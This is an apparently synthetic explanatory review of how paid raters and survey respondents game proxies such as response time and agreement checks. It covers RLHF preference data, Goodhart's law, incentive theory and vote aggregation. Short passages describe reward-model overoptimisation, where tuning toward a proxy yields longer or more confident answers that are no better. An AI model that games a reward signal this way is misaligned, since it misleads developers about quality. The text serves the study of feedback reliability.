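# Minimal-effort and strategic participants in human feedback: how proxy signals are gamed and when feedback still works

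## How human feedback comes to depend on proxy signals

Human feedback is any judgement that an organisation collects from people to settle a question, such as what the public thinks, which hotel should top a list, or which of two answers a chatbot should have given. The participants who supply it are often strangers working online for small payments, and the organisation can seldom tell directly whether a judgement is good. Organisations therefore use a proxy, a signal that is easy to measure and usually goes along with quality, such as response time or agreement with other participants. A participant who works out what the proxy is can try to score well on it without judging carefully.

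Suppose a company pays a rater, someone who judges AI outputs, to compare two chatbot answers. She reads a question and answers A and B, then clicks on the answer she thinks is better. The company learns that she chose B and took 95 seconds, but it doesn't see whether she read either answer to the end.

Developers use raters' choices in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form. Raters compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then tunes the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A)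 − r(B))). This chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the formula has no term for whether a rater read the answers.

### The proxy chain

Several stand-ins lie between the quality of an answer and the behaviour of the finished chatbot, and each serves as a measure of the one before it:

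true quality → careful judgement → time spent → recorded time → acceptance and pay → reward model → behaviour of the AI

Even a careful judgement is an imperfect proxy for true quality. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared pairs of long answers to deliberately hard questions about news stories, research papers and other documents. They agreed only moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Whoever supplies the answers can exploit the difference between how good an answer seems and how good it is. For example, a developer who wants to win a public comparison could tune a chatbot to sound more confident without making it more accurate.

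Careful judgement takes time, so time spent looks like evidence of care. A plain comparison in the same study took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, so a rater who clicks after ten seconds on similar material is unlikely to have read it. A long response time is much weaker evidence that the rater was careful, because they may have been watching a film as they worked.

Recorded time is an even cruder signal, since it typically measures only the interval between the page loading and the click. CH-Wang and colleagues discarded extreme times to reduce the influence of breaks and distractions, which affect even honest raters. A rater can also fake a plausible time by leaving the task open while doing something else, and a script could do this for many tasks at once.

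Someone then has to decide whether a rater's work is acceptable. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the usual tests include agreement between raters and agreement with "gold" answers written by the designers. Designers must also decide whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses. A rater who knows of such a rule has a reason to choose the answers she expects others to choose. In some projects, contractors are also not paid until a manager approves their output, according to World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*, a Chinese-language news report on part-time AI rating. A middleman who bills the AI company for each accepted comparison could also aim for acceptance, and has little reason to check the quality of accepted work.

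Accepted clicks train the reward model, but Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times. Response time therefore matters mainly when it is used to decide whose clicks to accept. Anyone with a stake in what the chatbot will say would try to influence the reward model. A vendor who wanted the chatbot to recommend a product could pass every earlier check by working slowly and well on all the comparisons except the few that mention it.

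The last link can fail without any cheating, because the developer's own optimisation does the aiming. OpenAI, in an account of its work on GPT-3-era models, describes the reward model's predictions as a proxy objective and reports what happened when training pushed on them. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move a model by about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. (Nats here are units of how far the tuned model's outputs have drifted from the original's. To drift as far by selection alone, one would have to draw about 60,000 answers each time and keep the highest-scoring one.)

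This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). How far and how fast a given proxy collapses has to be worked out with formal models and experiments.

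### Four kinds of participant

People give bad feedback for different reasons, and a remedy that suits one reason can be useless against another.

Some participants read and think carefully but still answer wrongly, or have no settled view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in a public dataset who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude, an answer from somebody who has no opinion. The scores might equally come from somebody who dragged a slider without looking, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Ghafouri and colleagues support their reading by reporting that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which are items that tell the reader which answer to choose. If they are right, filtering out low-effort raters will leave much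 of the inconsistency in place.

A minimal-effort participant does the least that still earns the reward and has no wish to influence the result. *DxHF* (2025), which proposes an interface for comparing long answers, starts from the observation that some crowdsourced raters work carefully while others rush. A minimal-effort participant also avoids cheating that takes more effort than doing the task, so they will read the answers if that is the easiest way to finish.

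Participants who act strategically to get paid put effort into passing checks. In practice, they are hard to distinguish from minimal-effort participants. Online opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for a small reward, are one example. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, describes "bogus respondents" who make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish as fast as they can without being disqualified. They claim unusually often to be young or Hispanic. Pew suggests this could be strategic, because researchers seek out both groups and claiming to belong to one can qualify a respondent for more surveys. It could also involve no strategy, because surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question and bogus respondents tend to answer yes whatever the topic. In either case, the false claims distort survey results for these groups. In a 2023 Pew study, the average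 error for young and Hispanic adults was nearly twice that for the general population.

Finally, a participant can act strategically to influence what the system concludes. Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi, in *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud*, traced fraudulent Amazon reviews back to writers on crowdsourcing sites such as RapidWorkers. The reviews often read like legitimate opinions. Checking for effort doesn't address this problem, because someone may write a fraudulent review attentively and without rushing. The writer and the client can also have different motives, with the writer wanting the fee and the client wanting the sales.

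*Worker types and personality traits in crowdsourcing relevance labels* classifies workers by behaviour rather than motive. It uses completion time, the share of useful labels and accuracy to divide them into Spammer, Sloppy, Incompetent, Competent and Diligent. A saboteur who labelled most items carefully could therefore be classed as Diligent until someone checked accuracy on the items the saboteur wanted to corrupt.

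### Satisficing

Minimal effort is often a response to the task rather than a fixed trait of the person. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the word satisficing for giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one. Answering well requires understanding the question, searching one's memory, forming a judgement and matching it to the available options. A satisficer does these steps less thoroughly or skips some, for instance by choosing the same point on the scale for item after item. Krosnick argued that satisficing is more likely when the task is hard or when the person has low ability or motivation.

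Comparing chatbot answers can involve all three causes at once. The task is hard, and even after seven minutes of reading, agreement was only moderate. Raters who know nothing about medicine or tax law have little ability to judge answers on those subjects. Motivation depends on whether judging correctly makes a difference to the rater, and it makes very little when the company sees only a click and a time. Besides trying to catch people who make little effort, an organiser can make the task easier, as *DxHF* tries to do by highlighting differences between the claims in the two answers, or match raters to subjects they know.

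### Starvation and distortion

Low effort harms a feedback loop by starving it of informative feedback when answers are empty, people leave, or filters throw too much away. It also distorts the loop when feedback is plentiful but biased, so that the system learns the wrong thing.

Survey participants may skip questions or answer them inaccurately. Wang, Hatzinger and colleagues (2024) found both problems in *Burden and Inattentive Responding in a 12-Month Intensive Longitudinal Study*, for which they interviewed 31 young adults at the end of a year of health surveys on their phones. Participants received hourly surveys for four days every two weeks, and earned $10 for each four-day period if they completed at least eight surveys a day. One woman said that on days when she couldn't reach eight, she "would just not bother". Completing seven would have earned her nothing, so the researchers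 lost the surveys she could have completed. Another participant, when asked how tense or stressed she felt, would often click the middle option because she was not feeling anything strongly. If enough people do this when they are tense, the data will make the population look calmer than it is, and there will be no missing answers to alert the researchers.

The second example is less certain than it looks, because another participant whose answers also drifted towards the middle in the last months thought they were accurate. By then, she mostly did feel moderate. The interviews probably understate starvation, because they included only people who had completed the full year and missed those the surveys had driven away.

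Careless answers can skew feedback in one direction instead of cancelling out. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, people scored how harmful prompts were. Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent raters. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better is an open question. Removing raters also reduces the amount of feedback available.

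### Organisers who punish speed and organisers who reward it

Survey companies commonly treat a fast finish, which they call speeding, as a sign of carelessness. They may withhold payment from a respondent who finishes in less than a set minimum time, or remove that person's answers from the data. A piece rate, by contrast, rewards speed. Suppose the company in the opening example pays $3 per comparison. A rater who takes the full seven minutes earns about $26 an hour, and one who clicks after a minute earns $180.

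Time limits on AI rating work, like piece rates, encourage raters to hurry. Raters of Google's earlier Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes per response, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer on a project for a leading AI lab describes how the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay when work ran over. Some organisers reward speed but check quality separately. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on office tasks, the researchers measured how long people needed and gave bonuses based partly on speed. The top quarter of annotators whose work met the quality standard received 1.5 times the base daily salary. Work that failed an expert's assessment scored zero for the task and went back for revision,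 and the extra time counted towards the annotator's total. This design can work when an expert can recognise bad work, such as a faulty spreadsheet, but it is harder to copy when annotators are asked for opinions.

A third use of response time is spreading among researchers who train reward models. Echenique and colleagues and *ResponseRank* (2025) both treat a fast choice as a sign of strong preference, on the grounds that people decide quickly when one option is clearly better to them and slowly when they are close to indifferent. Experiments on choices such as food support this well. But a two-second click from someone who read nothing would also count as a strong preference, while a survey company would discard it.

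The interviews by Wang and colleagues suggest that people answer quickly for different reasons. Response times alone cannot distinguish between one participant, who could finish a survey in 15 or 20 seconds because the questions never changed and he knew his answers, and another, who rushed during her final exams and thought her answers were worse for it.

### What it means for a mechanism to survive

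A filter, a payment rule or a way of combining answers still works if its output tracks quality after participants have adapted to it. Suppose the company rejects every comparison that takes less than 60 seconds. In the first week, the rule removes people who click without reading. A month later, the clickers have learned to wait out the minute, and rejections fall to almost nothing, which can look like success. To find out whether the rule still works, the company has to check whether the choices it accepts match, for example, the verdicts of experts who had unlimited time, and whether they match better than choices collected without the rule. OpenAI gives similar advice about reward models, which is to track performance on the true objective while optimising the proxy. The check is expensive, which is why organisers wanted a proxy in the first place.

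Adapting to a check can also improve participants' answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a fifth of the hourly surveys contained a question with an obvious answer, such as the colour of the sky. Of the 31 people interviewed, 23 recognised these as attention tests and 16 said they answered differently because of them. Some said the questions interrupted their rhythm and made them go back and read properly. Many of these participants liked the study and wanted it to succeed. Someone answering forty surveys a day for money would learn only that such questions must be answered correctly, and could keep guessing at the rest. A mechanism may work with one kind of participant and fail with another, so reports that it works need to describe who was trying to get past it.

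## Theory: why response time and other proxies stop tracking quality

A proxy can stop tracking quality even when every participant is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant classify proxy failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. Only adversarial failure requires someone whose aims differ from the organiser's. Response time can fail in all four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

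### Four ways response time can fail

Regressional failure comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + noise, where G is the goal, or what the organiser cares about. Let M be the time a rater spends comparing two chatbot answers, and G the part she spends reading and thinking. The noise is everything else, such as a slow connection or a ringing phone. Suppose G and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally from one rater to the next. If a rater took four minutes longer than average, the best guess is that two of those minutes went on extra reading and two on delays. A company that keeps only its slowest raters will get people who are more careful than average, but less careful than their times suggest.

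*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed agents, compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. It treats regressional failure as the easiest type to handle, because an organiser who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it accordingly. Here, the company would credit raters with half of their extra time.

A fixed discount works only if the noise rarely takes enormous values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with other kinds of noise. With bell-curve noise, the damage is slight. But if extreme values are much more common in the noise than in the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Response times probably have this kind of noise, since people leave tasks open over lunch. Ten minutes could reflect careful reading or a phone call, so it is some evidence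 of care. Three hours almost certainly reflects an interruption and gives almost no evidence of how the rater read. The best guess about her care then falls back to the average, so among very long times, a longer time predicts less care.

Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose raters in a pilot study took between two and eight minutes, and slower raters agreed more often with experts. That trend is unlikely to continue up to 20 minutes, because a rater who has already read both answers twice has little to gain from more time. The measuring instrument can also become inaccurate at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Similarly, a task page that logs raters out after 15 minutes would record 15 minutes for anyone who needed longer.

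Causal failure results from the organiser's own intervention. Suppose attention makes raters take longer and judge better. The organiser notices that slower answers are better and disables the submit button for the first two minutes. Response times rise without any increase in attention. The rule also destroys information, because an expert who needed 40 seconds and a careless rater who needed five now both record two minutes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel in AI training, where a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores if informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

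The correlation can also weaken when quality improves, so a weaker correlation isn't proof of harm. If the company trained all its raters to be equally attentive, quality would rise, but the remaining differences in time would mostly reflect reading speed and would no longer predict quality. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about test scores. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests are likely to correlate less.

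In adversarial failure, participants respond to the measure in ways that serve their own aims. The best-known version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A rater does much the same by leaving a task open so that the response time looks respectable.

Manheim and Garrabrant also model someone who uses the organiser's selection rule to reach a separate goal. For example, a rater might secretly work for a manufacturer and know that the company collecting the ratings discards fast answers. She could vote honestly every time, but slowly when her employer's product deserves to win and quickly when it deserves to lose. The company would then discard most of her votes against the product, even though her average response time would look ordinary.

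### Why effort moves to the part of the job that earns money

Paying for a proxy also changes how people divide their effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking, and preferred a fixed wage. Economists had struggled to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages when they could reward performance, and the opponents' argument was one explanation.

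In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. For a rater, these could be finishing comparisons and reading them carefully. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. When the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly to the worker, while C₁₂ describes how much effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. The denominator reflects the older point that incentives should be weaker when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). The second task adds the subtraction in the numerator, which means the rate should be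 lower the more the two tasks compete for the worker's effort and the more the unmeasured one matters.

Suppose C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5 and an extra unit of effort on finishing comparisons is worth $1 to the company. If an extra unit of care is also worth $1, the numerator is $0.50. If care is worth $2, the numerator is zero, and the company should pay no piece rate. If care is worth $3, the numerator is −$0.50, so the company would ideally pay raters less the more they finished. But a rater can always finish less without extra effort, so she would collect the reward for slowness by doing nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of case to show that the best incentive for a useful activity can be exactly zero, even if the employer can measure that activity perfectly.

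They prove a starker result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Both kinds of effort come out of the same pool. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best.

The case for weak incentives depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers enjoy working up to a point, and that within this limit they will divide their effort as the employer asks. If a minimal-effort participant's limit is close to zero, they will put in almost no effort for a flat fee. The case is therefore stronger for trained staff who care about the subject than for strangers who will do a few tasks and leave.

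An employer can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. They also show that restricting other activities during working hours can substitute for performance pay, because it leaves the worker with fewer competing uses for her time. A company can't easily impose such restrictions on raters who work at home. The theory predicts more performance pay for home workers, but it also implies that performance pay is a poor choice when quality is hard to measure. Both conditions apply to online rating, so performance pay and fixed pay each have drawbacks.

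### Losses along a chain of proxies

A proxy for a proxy loses information even before anyone responds to an incentive. Recorded time is three links away from true quality. Suppose each link is linear with a correlation of 0.8, and the errors at different links are unrelated. The correlation between quality and recorded time is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one measure that the other can account for, so a measure one link from quality can account for 64 per cent of the variation in quality, but recorded time can account for only 26 per cent.

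The 0.51 figure depends heavily on the assumption about errors. With three correlations of 0.8, the correlation between the two ends of the chain can be anywhere from −0.35 to 1. It would be below 0.51 if, for instance, people whose judgements are unusually good for the care they take also tend to read fast.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, examine what happens when people at each level also have a reason to raise their own measure. They argue that a proxy comes under pressure to drift away from its goal whenever scoring well has consequences and the system is complex enough to contain ways of scoring well that bypass the goal. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Live rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents bred rats for the money.

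In an organisation with several levels, the proxy that one level sets becomes the goal of the level below. John and colleagues describe a profit-seeking corporation that gives its sales department a revenue target. The department then rewards its staff for the number of phone calls, so they keep their calls short and lose sales. The market limits this problem, because a firm whose measures drift too far from profit will go bankrupt. Its managers therefore have a reason to correct the sales department, which has a reason to correct its staff. John and colleagues call this downward pressure a proxy cascade.

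The structure is similar when an AI company buys comparisons from a vendor that pays raters. Customers who abandon a bad chatbot put pressure on the company, which can then put pressure on the vendor. But this improves the ratings only if customers notice the fault and the company can trace it to careless raters. If customers also like confident wrong answers, they will reward the fault. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to persist where the people who set the measure face few constraints.

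They also expect an arms race, in which the organiser answers each new trick with a higher threshold or an additional measure. For example, the organiser might raise the minimum time from two minutes to three, then add attention checks.

The journal published 20 commentaries with the article, and several dispute parts of the account. Mihnea Moldoveanu, a management scholar, attributes proxy failure to a gap in skill: employers hire people who know more about the task than they do, and that knowledge also makes those people better at gaming the measure. In his example, a salesperson earns a higher commission rate on larger quarterly sales. By moving a year's $4 million of sales into one quarter, she earns $650,000 instead of $400,000. John and colleagues reply that proxy failure doesn't require skill, since natural selection and machine learning can also produce whatever scores well. Feedback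 systems partly support both views. Waiting for a timer takes no skill, but the manufacturer's employee who was slow only when it suited her had to understand how the company filtered its data.

Tuomas Pernu of the University of Eastern Finland objects that whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal one adopts. John and colleagues accept this and say that any claim of failure refers to a particular goal. For example, a vendor who bills for each accepted comparison can make money even when the AI company is paying for uninformative comparisons.

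Other commentators gave examples of measures that had been poor from the start. In response, John and colleagues distinguished open failure, in which a proxy is inadequate for reasons unrelated to anyone's pursuit of it, from closed failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. The drop to 0.51 along the chain is an open failure. The remedy depends on the type of failure, because relying more heavily on the proxy can help with an open failure but tends to worsen a closed one.

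Some commentators suggested using several proxies at once. John and colleagues agree that this can slow the failure, but add that an organiser who wants to rank people consistently must eventually combine the measures into one number, which participants can aim at. A company that adds up response time, attention checks and agreement between raters has set a harder target, but raters can still learn what raises their score.

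The ecologist Peter Nonacs thinks that two of the article's biological examples are not failures. He argues that whether a signal lasts depends on how much harm mistakes do and who suffers it. Harmless species copy the warning colours of poisonous ones, yet predators still avoid those colours because attacking a poisonous animal is so dangerous. By the same reasoning, if losing a careful rater is expensive, a company may sensibly keep a check that lets some guessers through.

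### What it costs to pass without doing the work

John and colleagues observe that actions that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort than actions that also serve the goal. When the manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists for each keystroke, they apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. A check separates careful people from careless ones only if passing it without doing the work takes nearly as much effort as doing the work.

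Let c be the time and effort a rater needs to read carefully, and let k be the time and effort needed to get past the check without reading. If both ways of working are equally sure to earn the payment, raising it doesn't make careful work more attractive. Careful work is the better choice only if c − k is smaller than whatever else the rater gains from doing the job properly, such as interest or a clear conscience. If the rater gains nothing else, k has to be larger than c.

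A minimum-time rule can fall far short of this condition. Suppose a comparison pays $1, careful work takes six minutes, a guess takes 20 seconds, and the company rejects any answer that arrives in less than two minutes.

| Way of working | Average time per comparison | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 6 minutes | $10 |
| Guessing, with no minimum time | 20 seconds | $180 |
| Guessing, with a two-minute minimum | 2 minutes | $30 |
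| The same, with three tasks open at once | 40 seconds | $90 |
| The same, with six tasks open at once | 20 seconds | $180 |

The rule cuts the guesser's pay by five-sixths, but she still earns three times as much as a careful rater. She is also idle for 100 of every 120 seconds, so she can restore her original pay by keeping six tasks open at once. The company could allow only one open task per person, but she could still use the idle time to do another company's tasks or watch a film.

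A longer minimum response time hurts honest raters first. With a six-minute cut-off, a guesser who opens one task at a time earns $10 an hour, the same as a careful rater, for about three minutes of actual work in that hour. If she opens 18 tasks at once, she is back to $180 an hour. A careful rater who needs only five minutes has to wait or lose her dollar, and if she leaves, the company loses her feedback.

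A check that depends on the content of the task can come closer to meeting the condition. Suppose a careful rater spends four of the six minutes reading and two comparing the answers, and the company asks a question that only someone who has read both could get right. A rater who reads, answers the question and then guesses which answer is better needs four minutes and 20 seconds, and earns about $14 an hour, compared with $10 for careful work. A little pride in the job might outweigh that difference. This assumes she has no faster way to answer the question, such as pasting the text into another chatbot.

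### What response time measures when nobody games it

Response time can still reveal how strongly people prefer one option when they answer at their own pace. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which Echenique and colleagues describe as the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience.

Picture a person's leaning between options A and B as a point that starts at zero and moves at random. On average it drifts by v each second, towards A if v is positive and towards B if v is negative. When it reaches a barrier at +a the person chooses A, and when it reaches −a she chooses B. The response time is how long this takes. A strong preference means a fast drift, and so usually a quick decision. If the random movement has a variance of one per second, and a choice of A counts as +1 and B as −1, then

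chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The chance of choosing A follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with 2av as the difference between the two scores. Bradley–Terry is therefore what remains of the model when one ignores the times. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time cancels the tanh terms and leaves v/a, the strength of the preference relative to how much evidence the person needs before deciding.

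With a = 1 and v = 0.5, the person chooses A 73 per cent of the time. The mean choice is 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92 seconds, so their ratio is 0.50, as expected.

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. A person chooses A 98.2 per cent of the time with v = 2 and 99.8 per cent with v = 3. Telling the two apart reliably would take hundreds of choices, but the mean time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 seconds, which is easier to detect. *ResponseRank* points out that preference strength matters especially when choices are this one-sided, because small errors in the learned values can then change outcomes greatly.

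The estimate is sensitive to any recorded time that isn't spent deciding. With v = 0.5, one second of waiting that the model leaves out raises the mean time to 1.92 seconds and cuts the estimate from 0.50 to 0.24. With v = 3, the same second cuts the estimate from 3 to 0.75, so the error is largest for strong preferences, where response times would otherwise help most. Stronger preferences still receive higher estimates if everyone waits exactly one second, but even the order can be wrong if some people wait longer than others.

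Honest people also spend time on things other than deciding. Psychologists call this non-decision time, and Echenique and colleagues mention an extension of the model that allows for it. The adjustment is modest for a choice between two snacks, but it would be far larger for two long chatbot answers, where a rater may spend several minutes reading and a few seconds deciding.

### Learning preferences from response times

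Recent methods use these formulas to learn more from each answer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices with response times to find the best of several options with a limited number of questions. Adding response times consistently improved the results in tests on three real-world datasets. The method assumes that the non-decision time is known. According to the paper, reliable times may be hard to obtain from crowdsourced workers, whose attention varies.

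*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) applies the model to reward learning. It sets the drift equal to the difference between the two options' rewards, so a single reward function explains both which option a person picks and how long she takes. All recorded time then counts as evidence about the reward. If a rater stops to answer the door, the delay counts as evidence that she finds the two options almost equally good.

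Echenique and colleagues let each person have their own drift, which matters when people disagree. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters mildly prefer A (v = 0.5), 30 per cent strongly prefer B (v = −2), and everyone has a = 1. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the mean choice is 0.03, slightly in favour of A. But the mean drift is −0.25, so the average preference is for B. Detecting this requires response times as well as choices, because people who prefer B decide in about half the time.

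The effect of guessers on such estimates depends on their speed. Suppose that 80 per cent of answers come from careful people with a = 1 and v = 0.5, and that the rest are random clicks. If the guessers click after a tenth of a second, the ratio of mean choice to mean time hardly changes, from 0.50 to 0.49, because they add almost nothing to either. If they wait for five seconds first, it falls to 0.21. A minimum-time rule that led guessers to wait would therefore make this estimate worse. If fast guessers always click on the same side and that side always shows A, the ratio rises to 0.75, although the company can prevent this by randomising the positions. Randomising does not protect a method that infers preference strength from each individual response time, because the method would treat every fast click as a strong preference.

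Strategic participants can exploit the same assumption. If the system counts a fast vote as a strong one, a rater who wants A to win should vote for A as quickly as she can. If the company also rejects answers that arrive too fast, she should vote just after the cut-off, so that she passes for a careful reader while still faking a strong preference.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* proposes using eye-tracking to monitor attention and filter out unreliable responses. This would make faking harder, because a rater would have to keep moving her eyes over the text instead of leaving the page open. But she could still do that without thinking about what she was reading.

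## Theory: how much careless or strategic feedback an average can absorb

An organiser who can't tell which raters are guessing can still collect many judgements of the same pair of answers and average them. Whether the guesses cancel out depends less on how many raters are careless than on whether those raters make the same mistakes.

### Raters who guess at random

Suppose a share e of raters choose at random, and the rest prefer answer A with probability p. The expected share of votes for A is then

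(1 − e)p + e/2

If careful raters prefer A 70 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of raters guess, A gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66 per cent of the votes, and still wins. With enough votes, A would win at any level of guessing below 100 per cent, because random votes shrink its lead but never reverse it.

To make up for the guessers, the company needs more votes. The number needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, and A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 16, so the company needs (20/16)², or about 1.56, times as many votes. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, guarantees that 58 careful raters will pick the wrong winner at most 1 per cent of the time. With the guessers mixed in, the same guarantee requires 90 raters. If half of all raters guess, the company needs four times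 as many votes as it would with only careful raters, and if 90 per cent guess, 100 times as many.

A reward model also has to learn how much better A is. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out its training loss, which is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A equals the observed share. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between the two scores is therefore the log-odds, ln(share/(1 − share)). If 20 per cent of raters guess, a 70 per cent share among careful raters becomes 66 per cent overall, and the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The gap shrinks much more when the preference is strong. If 99 per cent of careful raters prefer A, it falls from 4.60 to 2.11, and no gap can exceed 2.20 at this rate of guessing.

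This uneven shrinkage can reverse a decision that covers many questions. Suppose a developer must decide whether a chatbot should make jokes. On three-quarters of questions, 70 per cent of careful raters prefer the answer with a joke. On the rest, such as questions about bereavement, 95 per cent prefer the answer without one. The average gap in log-odds is 0.75 × 0.85 − 0.25 × 2.94, or −0.10, so the chatbot shouldn't joke. If 20 per cent of raters guess, the average becomes +0.04. Most raters still prefer the right answer on every question, but the average now favours jokes. A chatbot that learned to joke only on suitable questions would avoid the problem.

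### Raters who share a shortcut

Minimal-effort raters may not choose at random. A quick rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, takes no more effort than guessing and looks more like a real opinion. Suppose a share s of raters follow this rule on a pair where the longer answer is worse. The better answer then gets only (1 − s)p of the votes, and it loses once

s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If 70 per cent of careful raters prefer the right answer, it loses once length-pickers exceed 28.6 per cent of all raters. If only 55 per cent prefer it, it loses once length-pickers exceed 9.1 per cent. Beyond those thresholds, more votes only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

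A weak shared tendency does less harm than a strict rule. If the careless raters chose the longer answer only 60 per cent of the time, they would have to make up two-thirds of the crowd to overturn a 70 per cent majority. A small group that follows a strict rule can do more damage than a large group of guessers, so an organiser should worry more about shared shortcuts than about noise.

Average accuracy can fail to reveal a shortcut. If the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs, a rater who always picks it will be right 70 per cent of the time, which could be as often as a careful rater. But the careful rater's mistakes are scattered, while the other rater's all fall on the pairs from which a reward model could learn that short answers are sometimes better. Randomising the positions of the answers doesn't help, but the company can include golden questions, tasks whose right answer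 it already knows, in which the shorter answer is better.

There is a standard way to estimate how much information overlapping errors destroy. If n raters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are worth about nine, and no number of raters is worth more than ten.

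Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to AI models that judge other models' answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

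Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable, so a low average isn't proof of safety either. These results come from machines, and human raters' errors may overlap more or less than machines' errors do. Ghafouri and colleagues' inconsistent raters gave low harm scores, which suggests that human errors can also go mostly in one direction.

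### Weighting raters by how often they agree

Instead of counting every vote equally, a company could try to work out who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without knowing any right answers. Their example was the compilation of patient records, where the true answer may never be available. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

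1. Take the majority answer to each task as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often she matches those answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

A rater's weight is the log-odds of her estimated accuracy. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one 90 per cent rater outvotes five 60 per cent raters. Someone who answers by coin flip has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the procedure counts her votes for the opposite answer.

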